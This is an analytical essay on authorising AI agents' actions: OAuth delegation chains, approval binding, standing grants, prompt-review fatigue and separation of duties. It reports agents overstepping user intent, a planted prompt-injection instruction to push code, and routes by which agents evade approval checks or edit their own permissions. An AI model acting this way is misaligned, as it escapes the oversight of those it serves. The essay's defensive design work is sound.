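The distinction is older than OAuth. In 1992, Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber published *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, which sets out a logic for deciding whose request a computer has received. Its central relation is "speaks for". If A speaks for B, a service may treat anything A says as if B had said it:

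if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

The "speaks for" relation is transitive. If a sub-agent speaks for the payment agent, and the payment agent speaks for the manager, then the sub-agent speaks for the manager. This step does not limit what the sub-agent can say on the manager's behalf.

In these terms, the manager's click on the €30,000 payment was a statement to the runtime. The payment system never received it and acted on the agent's statement alone.

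*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) equates unconditional "speaks for" with impersonation. The 1992 logic also covers delegation, through a compound principal such as "the agent for the manager". An access list can give this pair its own entry, with fewer rights than either party has alone. A person can also adopt a role with fewer rights and delegate only that role.

### Exchanging one token for another

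RFC 8693 describes how a program trades a token it has for one it can use at another service. Suppose a director asks the payment agent to pay the printing firm €30,000.

1. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the director, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. It also specifies the payment system as the target and can request particular scopes.
2. The server validates both tokens. The director's token may include a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for the director, and the server can use this field in its decision.
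3. If the request satisfies the company's policy, the server issues a new token for the payment system.
4. The agent presents the new token with its payment request.

A simplified version of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "release-payment",
  "sub": "director",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token. The top-level "sub" field identifies the subject, the person the agent acts for, and "act" identifies the actor. If the agent had sent only the director's token in the first step, the result would have been impersonation. Even when the agent sends both the director's token and its own, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both the director and the agent.

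The token doesn't contain a payment limit. The payment system has to look up the director's limit, the agent's limit or both, and Jones and colleagues leave that choice to each deployment. The standard also doesn't define a field for an approver, so the token would look the same if the manager had approved the director's request.

An agent that requests two scopes at two services is asking for both scopes at both services, even if it needs only one scope at each. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so cancelling the director's original token doesn't cancel the agent's new one unless the company builds something further.

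### A recorded chain does not narrow authority

When the payment agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the server can place one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "release-payment",
  "sub": "director",
  "act": {
    "sub": "release-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the current one, and the inner actor came earlier. The standard requires a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service may not decide access by checking the chain link by link.

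Suppose the company limits the payment agent to €5,000 but lets the release agent pay up to €50,000. The payment agent passes on the €30,000 invoice, and the release agent presents the token above. The token lists the payment agent as an earlier link in the chain, but the standard requires the payment system to ignore that agent's limit. The release agent therefore has more authority than the agent that called it, even though the record is complete and accurate.

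Under this standard, permissions can be narrowed only when the authorization server issues a token. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting tokens' scopes and keeping their lifetimes short to reduce abuse, but they don't require each new token to allow less than the last.

Red Hat's demonstration does narrow authority, because its policy engine allows only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain. This departs from RFC 8693's rule about earlier actors. Red Hat describes its tokens as following that standard, but it also reverses the fields, putting the current agent in the subject field and the user in the actor field.

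In one of Red Hat's examples, Alice delegates to summarizer-tech, which delegates to reviewer-ops. The token lists reviewer-ops as the subject, summarizer-tech as the outer actor and Alice as the inner actor. Under the standard, this means that summarizer-tech is acting for reviewer-ops and Alice is an earlier actor. A service that follows the standard would therefore ignore Alice, the only person in the chain. Red Hat's policy engine handles this convention, but another organisation's service might not.

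### Forwarding a received token

Since its June 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification has forbidden a tool server, the program that provides a tool to an agent, from skipping the exchange and forwarding the token it received to another service. The server must accept only tokens issued for it, and to call a bank, it needs a separate token issued for the bank.

Forwarding makes it hard for the bank to tell the tool server from the agent that called it. It also requires several services to accept the same token, which lets any one of them use it at the others. The Model Context Protocol's rule removes both problems, and a token exchange is one way to follow it while keeping the person's identity in the new token.

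But the rule doesn't limit what the second token may allow. A payment tool could forward nothing and still contact the bank using an account with a higher limit than the manager's.

### Drafts for longer chains

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to make delegation chains more reliable. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after at most six months unless renewed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, publishes them without necessarily endorsing them.

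When a request passes from A to B to C to D, each token exchange can be valid even though D, the service at the end, has no standard way to learn the whole path. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the workflow an identifier that stays the same throughout and sets rules for extending and revealing the chain.

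A company using the draft chooses what evidence of the delegation chain to require. In the "declared" profiles, services trust the authorization server to report the chain correctly. In the "verified" profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and each new token includes a cryptographic summary that ties it to the earlier steps. The company also chooses whether services see the full chain, part of it or only the current actor, which makes six profiles. Showing only the current actor is the most private option, but a service then can't base its decisions on the earlier ones.

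A party joins this chain only when it acts toward a later step. The release agent joins when it exchanges a token to call the payment system, not when it receives the job. So a manager who clicks "approve" but never exchanges a token would be missing from the chain, even if the agents had signed it correctly. The draft also does not cover business authorization policy, which includes the approver limit.

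*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) focuses on identifying each party. The subject remains the person who authorized the work, and the immediate actor is listed outermost. Each actor's entry must identify the issuer or naming system that its identifier comes from, because two organizations might both use the name "payment-agent". The entry should also classify the actor, for example as an AI agent. If that label is missing, a service that sets different rules for people and agents must treat the actor as unclassified.

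The draft recommends that services handling sensitive requests check the subject and the current actor as a pair. It doesn't standardise which agents may act for which people. It also explains that a service shouldn't rely too heavily on a nested actor, because an issuer that copies earlier actors into a new token has not necessarily authenticated them itself.

Two companion drafts address that weakness. In one, published through the IETF in July, each actor signs its own step. In the other, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026), signed receipts record which issuer added each actor. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) proposes a separate "delegation_chain" field, intended to prevent privileges from growing between steps and to support audits.

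| Draft | Version | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 15 June 2026 | Expires on 17 December |
| McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | Past its expiry date of 1 November |
| Companion on actors' own proofs | 4 July 2026 | Expires on 5 January 2027 |
| Companion on issuers' receipts | April 2026 | Past the six-month limit |
| Zhu and colleagues | March 2026 | Past the six-month limit |

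None of the five is a standard, so if a company adopts one now, other organisations' services may not support it. Signatures would help an investigator prove that an agent took part in a payment, but they don't show that the agent, or anyone who approved the payment, had enough authority.

### A proof that an agent's access starts with a person

Ibrahim and Li add the delegation chain to the company's access rules instead of putting it in a token, and check it whenever an agent makes a request. They use OpenFGA, which represents permissions as relationships, such as "Bob is a viewer of this folder". They add relationships for agents, their current sessions and the parts of the organisation where each session may operate.

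An agent can open a folder only if someone who may open it has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour. When the hour ends, the next check fails, and there is no token left to cancel.

Their main theorem states that if agent a may perform action r on object o, then there is a person u such that:

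- u may perform r on o under the company's original rules,
- an unbroken path of valid delegations leads from u to a, and
- a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The proof assumes that chains begin only with people, and that the permission used to start a chain is no broader than the original one. It also assumes that agents are separate from existing accounts, that the added names are not already in use, and that the permission rules are not circular. If the added rules pass a permission from a folder to its contents, the original rules must do so too.

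The guarantee also holds in practice only if every request passes through an enforcement point, where a program can still stop it, and the records of delegations and sessions are accurate.

The theorem establishes that some authorized person delegated to the agent, but not that this person asked for the current action. Suppose a director and a manager both delegate to the same payment agent, and the manager asks it to pay €30,000. The director is authorized to release that sum, a valid delegation connects the director to the agent, and the agent has an active session. All three conditions hold, so the theorem doesn't rule out the payment. The manager could use the director's authority through the shared agent, which is the confused deputy problem again.

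The theorem also doesn't require the agents in the middle of a chain to have the permission, so a sub-agent could have access that the agent above it lacks, provided the person at the start has it. Ibrahim and Li include rules that can limit a delegation by time, place or other conditions, but they leave a formal treatment of narrowing scopes to future work.

One example shows the benefit of separate delegations. Alice's planning agent gives a document reader permission to view files, one of which contains a planted instruction to push code to production. The document reader can't follow the instruction because it has no access to the code repository. This protection would be weaker if the instruction reached the planning agent and led it to delegate repository access to a coding agent, since Alice has that access and the delegation chain would be valid.

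The extra checks usually add little delay. Ibrahim and Li tested synthetic versions of a file-sharing service and a workplace chat service. In the largest file-sharing test, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, up from 5.3 without the additions. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower. The chains in these tests had at most two further steps after the first agent.

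### A proof that tools narrow and approvals persist

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, prove something about each step of a chain. Let T(i) be the set of tools that agent i may use. If agent i calls agent j, the tools available for that call are

T(i → j) = T(i) ∩ T(j).

For a longer path π, the available tools are those that every agent on the path may use:

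T(π) = T(v₀) ∩ T(v₁) ∩ … ∩ T(vₖ).

T(π) is the intersection of the agents' sets of tools, so it can't include a tool that any one of them lacks. If the payment agent can't delete supplier records, it can't get them deleted by calling an agent that can.

This rule is stricter than Ibrahim and Li's. It works against least privilege because a main agent needs access to every tool its sub-agents will use. For example, if a sub-agent can read purchase orders but the payment agent that calls it can't, the sub-agent loses that ability for the task unless the company lets the payment agent read purchase orders too.

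Approval requirements combine in the opposite way. Let H(i, a) be true if agent i's policy requires human approval for action a. The requirement for the whole path is

H(π, a) = H(v₀, a) ∨ H(v₁, a) ∨ … ∨ H(vₖ, a),

where ∨ means "or". If any agent on the path needs approval for a payment, the whole path needs it, and the system stops unless it finds evidence of approval. An agent can't avoid the prompt by passing the payment to a sub-agent with looser rules.

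Limits on amounts need more care because several sub-agents can work at once. If an agent with a budget of €10,000 gives each of three sub-agents a budget of €10,000, the sub-agents can spend €30,000 together, even though no single budget has grown. Tripathi and colleagues require the amounts set aside for the agent and its sub-agents to total no more than the agent's remaining budget. Their budgets cover the cost of running agents, but payment limits have the same problem.

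All of these results assume that the system has correct information about the user, the tools and the data. They also assume that the company has written down every rule that matters and that agents can't bypass the check. The budget result also requires the system to reserve money so that two sub-agents can't claim the same euros.

Tripathi and colleagues' tests show what happens when the information is wrong. They compared their system with ordinary roles and lists of allowed tools on 1,936 events, 842 of which broke at least one rule.

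| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking events stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Permitted events stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Calls that weakened the caller's security level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

In 128 events, an agent tried to affect something outside the system without the necessary approval. The policy algebra caught 121 of them. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to actions that lacked a risk label. The proof still holds in such cases, but it doesn't prevent a payment that nobody has marked as needing approval.

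The 94.8% also includes events in which the system asked a person to decide. Of the 798 events it stopped or restricted, it denied 619, redirected 58 that were using up their budget without producing a result, and sent 121 for approval, where the outcome depends on who answers the prompt.

The policy algebra checks whether the role of the person who started the task permits the action and whether evidence of approval exists. It doesn't check whether the approver could have performed the action, so the manager could still approve a director's request for €30,000.

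### Three sets of recommendations

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), South, Marro and colleagues recommended building on OAuth. In their design, the agent has its own credential and a delegation token that links it to the user, so a service can verify who authorized the agent and within what limits. They also propose letting people state those limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into access rules that an auditor could inspect. They favour limits on resources, such as particular folders, over lists of allowed actions, because an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed.

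South also led the writing of *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops identity standards, published in October 2025. It recommends existing standards for today's simpler agents, and explicit delegation instead of impersonation. According to the paper, OAuth works reasonably well when one agent acts for one user inside one organisation, but long chains of sub-agents across organisations still need better ways to narrow authority at each step.

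Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from February 2026, treats delegation more broadly, as a decision about whether to hand over a task, to whom, and who will be responsible for the result. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. In long chains, the paper recommends stopping points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything the agents below it do or ask a human for fresh authority.

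All three favour narrowing authority at each delegation, but a chain that is acceptable under one may not be under another. Suppose the payment agent gives a narrow, correctly signed token to a sub-agent that often misreads invoices. The token would satisfy South, Marro and colleagues' design, since the service could verify the user, the agent and the limits. But under *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the payment agent should not have chosen that sub-agent.

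Ibrahim and Li object to relying on tokens for a different reason. A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while the circumstances that justified it may change. Their design checks current relationships instead, but it needs a central system that every agent can reach, which is easier to arrange inside one company than across several.

The stopping points in *Intelligent AI Delegation* are the most relevant to the approval problem because they bring a person back into a chain that has run for some time without one. For the €30,000 payment, that person would have to be a director.

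## What exactly an approval covers

A director with enough authority for the €30,000 payment may approve a goal, the use of a tool, or a whole session of work instead of that specific payment. The agent fills in the payee and the sum later. Because the approver limit can only be tested against a specific action, it can't be tested when the director clicks to approve.

### Goals, tools, sessions and single actions

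Suppose the agent asks the manager, who may release up to €10,000, for approval in one of four ways.

| What the manager approves | What the agent still chooses | Can the system compare it with the €10,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: "settle the printing firm's account" | Invoices, sum, bank account and tool | No, because there is no sum yet |
| A tool: "release payment" | Payee and sum | Only against the most the tool can pay, €50,000 |
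| A session: any payment until 6 p.m. | Payees, sums and number of payments | Only against the most the tool can pay, €50,000 each time |
| One action: €8,000 to the printing firm's account for one invoice | Nothing that affects the limit | Yes |

Checking an approval only once, when the approver clicks, is enough only if the approver may perform every action it covers. If A is the set of those actions, this condition is A ⊆ P(approver). For a single payment, A has one member and the test is easy. For the payment tool, A includes a €50,000 payment, so a strict system would refuse the manager's approval even if the next invoice were for €200. A lax system would accept the approval and let it cover a €30,000 payment.

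The system could instead compare each payment with the manager's limit when the agent proposes it, which would stop the €30,000 payment. But the manager would not have seen the smaller payments either, so the earlier "yes" would be weak evidence that anyone had decided to make them.

Vague approvals cause trouble even when the approver has every permission involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name.

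An approval prompt can show the exact command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A person who approves that command without opening the script has approved running the file without checking what it does.

### Tying an approval to one action

According to the UT Austin slides, an approval "binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". In their example, an agent needs approval to publish a makeup quiz for one student. The approver sees the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and two preconditions, that the student has made no attempts and that the quiz is still unpublished.

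The program then takes these steps:

1. It computes a digest of the request, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
2. When the person approves, it stores the digest with the approver's identity, the time, a 15-minute expiry and a number that works only once.
3. Just before acting, it recomputes the digest, checks the expiry, marks the number as used and compares the preconditions with the live course. If the student has already started the quiz, it stops and prepares a new request.
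4. It writes a receipt recording who approved the action, what the program rechecked and what actually changed.

According to the slides, students should compare the receipt with the outside world, because the agent's own report "is not evidence". For the printing firm, the digest would cover the sum, the bank account and the invoice. If the agent changed the sum from €8,000 to €9,000, the approval would fail, even though the manager could have approved €9,000 if asked.

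European payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018), a payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so the code could be a one-time password or a digital signature.

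The rule also covers bulk payments. Someone asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, about batch files, concerned that one might contain thousands of accounts. For a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. So one approval can cover many payments and still be exact, as long as the payer settles the list of payees and the total first.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that approvals of agent actions should meet the same standard. In four of the eight cases they could measure in their October 2026 audit of agent runtimes, the executed action could differ from the approved one.

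Dynamic linking protects a payer's consent to one payment from being used for another. It doesn't limit how much an employee may release, so the manager could still approve €30,000 to the printing firm with a correctly linked code, even without the authority to release that much.

### When the approver's rights change

At 3 p.m. on Monday, the manager approves a payment of €8,000. At 4 p.m. the company withdraws the manager's right to release payments. The payment runs on Tuesday morning.

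A check at approval shows that the manager could have released €8,000 on Monday afternoon, while a check at execution shows that the manager can't release it on Tuesday. Both results are correct, and the approver limit doesn't by itself determine when the approver must have the permission. The table adds the opposite case, in which the manager approves €30,000 and becomes a director before the payment runs.

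| When the system checks the manager's rights | €8,000; manager loses release rights | €30,000; manager becomes a director |
|---|---|---|
| At approval only | Runs | Refused |
| At execution only | Refused | Runs |
| At both times | Refused | Refused |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* supports the first row. It checks a delegation against the rights the delegator had when making it, even if the delegator's rights have since changed. Every delegation must also expire. If the manager's approval counted as a delegation lasting two days, the €8,000 payment would run. A good argument for this is that the manager had the authority when making the decision, and companies don't normally reopen an employee's past decisions when the employee changes jobs.

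*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) instead recommends rechecking authority and revocation immediately before any consequential effect, warning that an approval can be "authentic yet stale." This is the better policy if the company withdrew the manager's rights because it suspected fraud. If the manager merely moved to another department, the recheck is a minor nuisance, since a colleague can approve the payment again. Software rarely has access to the reason someone lost a right, so checking both at approval and just before the action seems the safer default for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

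A short expiry makes the question less pressing. Under UT Austin's 15-minute rule, Monday's approval would lapse at 3.15 p.m., before the manager lost any rights, and Tuesday's payment would need a new approval. But the slides' sample code doesn't check the approver's permissions, so if the company withdrew the manager's rights at 3.05, the payment could still run at 3.10.

### When the target changes

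An approval can also go out of date while the approver's rights stay the same. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which a session had approval to change a file, but another session updated the file first. The runtime rechecked the principal, the file's location, the type of operation and the version of the permission, and found them all still valid. It then overwrote the newer contents because it had not compared the file's current revision with the one the first session had read. The test was run only once, so it shows that this gap exists but not how often it causes problems.

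Separate checks can pass even when no single approval permits the action. Suppose one approval of an invoice is live but covers an old version, while another covers the current version but has been withdrawn. A program that looks first for a live approval and then for an approval of the current version will find both, although no live approval covers the current version. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes this problem using a ticket and its approvals. It proposes requiring that the same approval be live and name the whole effect of the change. The resource service must check this and make the change in one indivisible operation, so that nothing can alter in between.

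If a program crashes halfway through a payment, it may be unclear whether the money left. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), uses up the approval before the first irreversible step, so a retry can't reuse it to pay the printing firm twice. But someone may then have to approve the payment again even though no money moved.

### Approving an action or a kind of power

Exact binding doesn't help if the system never asks for approval. For example, a company might require approval before an agent emails an outsider, but the agent could instead add the outsider to a meeting, which sends them an invitation containing the details. The Five-Plane architecture therefore proposes tying approval to the capability an action needs rather than to a particular tool. In this example, the capability is sending information outside the company. Similarly, a customer-service agent would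 need approval for anything that gives a customer money or credit, so it couldn't avoid a threshold by splitting one large refund into many small credits.

This proposal and UT Austin's rule mostly settle different matters, although they look like opposites. The kind of power involved determines when the system must ask for approval, and a "yes" then permits the exact action proposed. The architecture's own audit record stores the proposed action beside the person's response, which fits well with tying each approval to an exact action.

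They do conflict if a company treats the "yes" as approval of the power to make transfers. A manager who approved one transfer would then have approved the next one too. That approval would also not specify an amount, which is the only difference between the transfers the manager may release and those the director may release.

Tying approval to powers also adds work, because someone must label every tool with the powers it uses. Tripathi and colleagues traced most of their system's missed approvals to actions without a risk label. The number of prompts also rises if every small credit needs approval. The architecture's published tests cover its policy engine with a simulated agent, so they don't measure how many prompts a real support team would face.

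### Standing grants

Many products let people answer "always allow" or "don't ask again", which approves actions that nobody has yet proposed. Wang and colleagues warn that such an answer can "silently widen the trusted surface". If the manager chooses "always allow payments to the printing firm" when approving a €200 invoice, that answer might later cover one for €30,000. It might also remain in force after the manager loses the right to release payments. The approver limit holds under a standing grant only if the system checks each later payment against the manager's current permissions.

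Broad grants are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands as of June 2026. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules covering a whole language interpreter, such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. It also reports that 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

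These rules don't necessarily express what people want. In a survey before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The paper's system, ConLeash, offers narrower standing permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants chose limited permissions about 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

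Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested the classifier that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier.

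People who can set rules in advance often choose to be asked each time instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for participants who approved every action, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. The two groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the study doesn't isolate the cause, but reducing the number of prompts evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

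*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system that helps scientists run large computations on shared machines. The agent in Pegasus AI Studio has standing permission to edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. It always needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such writes could change its own permission settings. An agent that could edit those settings freely could turn one narrow grant into any other. The agent also always needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

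The agent in Pegasus AI Studio runs under the user's own account and has no privilege the user lacks. Since the user is also the approver, the agent already stays within the approver's permissions, and the mandatory prompts protect the user's choice of what the agent must ask about. The published evidence consists of case studies and deployment tests, which show that the controls work as designed but not how carefully scientists answer the prompts.

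### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They seem to examine plans more closely than commands, even though a system can check a command against their permissions much more easily than a plan.

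In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than with their own files. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate reliable review.

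Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*.

| Group | Often approve at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Other respondents | 67% |
| Those aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
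| Those aware of none | 43% |

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, there was no statistically significant difference between careful code reviewers and other developers in how carefully they approved an agent's actions. Someone can study every line an agent writes and still approve the commands it runs without checking them. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to files were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Developers who knew of incidents tended to approve actions less carefully, even after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, the sample doesn't represent all developers, and the survey can't show cause and effect.

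Inattention also appears in complaints from users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports and found that weak review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the action's effect clear, with some reports falling into both groups.

### What a permission limit catches when nobody reads

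A manager who has clicked "approve" 50 times may approve the €30,000 payment without noticing the sum. Even then, the payment system detects that the sum exceeds the €10,000 limit in its records. The prompt should still show the sum, but the company no longer relies on a tired employee to enforce the limit.

Even with the approver limit, an inattentive manager can approve a payment of €8,000 to the wrong firm. Most of the evidence on attention comes from software development, where the person at the keyboard can usually run the dangerous command by hand, so the limit would probably have stopped few of the commands that Anthropic's testers let through. The limit is more useful in organisations that, like the invented company, give people different limits and ask them to approve actions on a shared account.

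It also checks only one action at a time. Four payments of €7,500 would each pass, although together they come to the €30,000 that the manager may not release in one payment. A cumulative limit in the payment system could stop them if it counted approved payments against the manager as well as against the agent's account. Such a limit would not catch combinations that have no total to count, such as reading a confidential report and then emailing a summary to an outsider. For these cases, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. A person then makes the decision, so the safeguard depends on that person reading the screen.

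## When one person both requests and approves

A company can also forbid anyone to handle a payment alone from start to finish, however small the sum. This rule, called separation of duties, splits an action between at least two people so that no one has full authority alone. An agent can undo the split if the system counts the agent as one party and the person who gave it the task as the other.

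Clark and Wilson made separation of duties central to commercial computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divided a purchase into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, the company's records should match what arrived unless some of those people conspire. Someone who does every step can place an order with a fictitious firm and pay it for goods that never arrive. In their model, the computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list keeps the duties separate.

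NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a US government catalogue of safeguards, includes a stricter form called dual authorization, or two-person control. Commands that an organisation considers too sensitive for one person need the approval of "two authorized individuals", according to the control's text in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. The organisation should consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response.

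The catalogue also has a general control on separation of duties. According to NIST's discussion of it in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider those systems together. This applies to agents because the request may be in a chat program while the approval is in the payment system.

### Two accounts, one person

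Suppose the invented company lets the manager draft payments and also release payments of up to €10,000, but never the same payment. For each payment a, the payment system checks that

drafter(a) ≠ releaser(a).

If the manager enters an €8,000 payment and tries to release it, the system blocks it. But the manager can tell the agent to pay the printing firm €8,000. The agent drafts the payment under its own account, the manager clicks "approve", and the payment goes out under the manager's login. The system allows it because the two accounts are different.

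| Who asked | Who drafted | Who released | Accounts | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | Manager | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Analyst | Analyst | Manager | 2 | 2 | Runs |
| Analyst | Agent | Manager | 2 | 2 | Runs |
| Manager | Agent | Manager | 2 | 1 | Runs |

The payment in the last row is authority amplification, because without the agent the manager would have needed a colleague's involvement. Running the action under the approver's credentials prevented the €30,000 payment but would not prevent this one. Checking only the approver's limit would not prevent it either, because the manager may release an €8,000 payment. The system would also have to check who requested the draft.

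Nash and Poland examined rules of this kind, known as dynamic separation of duty, in a reply to Clark and Wilson. Under such a rule, what people may do to an item depends on what they have already done to it. They gave an example of such a rule from commercial practice that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria of the time could not enforce on their own. They also described a widely used product for financial transactions that did enforce separation of duty, so the difficulty was in the official criteria rather than the software. With agents, the record of who has done what to an item has to include the person who gave the task as well as the account that carried it out.

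An agent can still provide some of the protection of a second party. If it drafts payments only from incoming invoices, on instructions that the manager can't change, the manager can't use it to invent a supplier. An agent that takes orders from the manager offers no protection against this kind of fraud, though it may notice an honest mistake.

### GitHub's rule for changes that Copilot writes

GitHub, a service where programmers store code and review each other's changes, faced this problem before it had a coding agent. A repository, which holds a project's code, can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request (a proposed code change) into the main version. Authors can't approve their own pull requests.

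In January 2022, GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests. Without this setting, a user could have an automated job supply the required approval and merge "a change that was not reviewed by another user". GitHub left these approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing set-ups.

The coding agent, Copilot, raised the same problem because it is the author of the pull requests it opens. The ban on approving one's own work would therefore not have stopped the person who gave it the task from approving them. According to *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, GitHub closed this gap in 2025, while the agent was still in public preview. In a repository that required approvals, a user who assigned an issue to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request, so someone else had to.

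By spring 2026, GitHub had changed the rule to let the requester approve the pull request, but that approval "won't count toward the required number of approvals". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still had this version in September. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page, gives the older version, in which the requester can't approve at all. The difference matters little in practice because both versions require another person's approval.

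The rule works because GitHub records who started each task. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot appears as the author of its changes and the person who started the task as co-author. This is a small delegation chain in which the person affects the decision, unlike the earlier actors in an OAuth token.

However, the rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. GitHub's spring wording also covers only the person who asks for the pull request, but anyone with write access (permission to change the repository's code) can later tell Copilot to revise it. If a colleague requests a revision and then approves the result, two people have taken part, but the original requester may never have seen the final code.

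### Running the code before anyone merges it

A repository can also have workflows, automated jobs that test or publish the code. Workflows often use secrets, such as the password for a company's web server. When Copilot proposes a change, GitHub by default doesn't run the workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, this default treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project.

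Only people with write access can make that click. They can normally also add their own workflow to a branch (a separate copy of the code), and that workflow will run with the repository's secrets. They may be unable to read the password, but they can have a program use it. So for ordinary repository secrets, the approver could have done the same thing without Copilot, and the approver limit is satisfied.

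GitHub also lets a company reserve secrets for a protected environment, such as the live website, where each job waits for named reviewers to approve it. Someone who isn't one of those reviewers can't use the secrets alone. Approving Copilot's workflow run doesn't give that person access either, because the job still needs the named reviewers' approval.

The click expands what Copilot can access more than what the approver can. GitHub keeps the repository's and organisation's Actions secrets out of Copilot's own working sessions and gives it only the secrets someone has set aside for it. Once a workflow runs, code that Copilot wrote may be able to use the Actions secrets too. The approver is therefore the last person who can check that code before it gets access to them.

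Since 13 March 2026, repository administrators have been able to remove this step so that workflows start as soon as Copilot submits code. GitHub introduced the option because waiting for a click delays test results. In its settings guide, GitHub warns that "unreviewed code written by Copilot" may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. As of November, GitHub still required the click by default.

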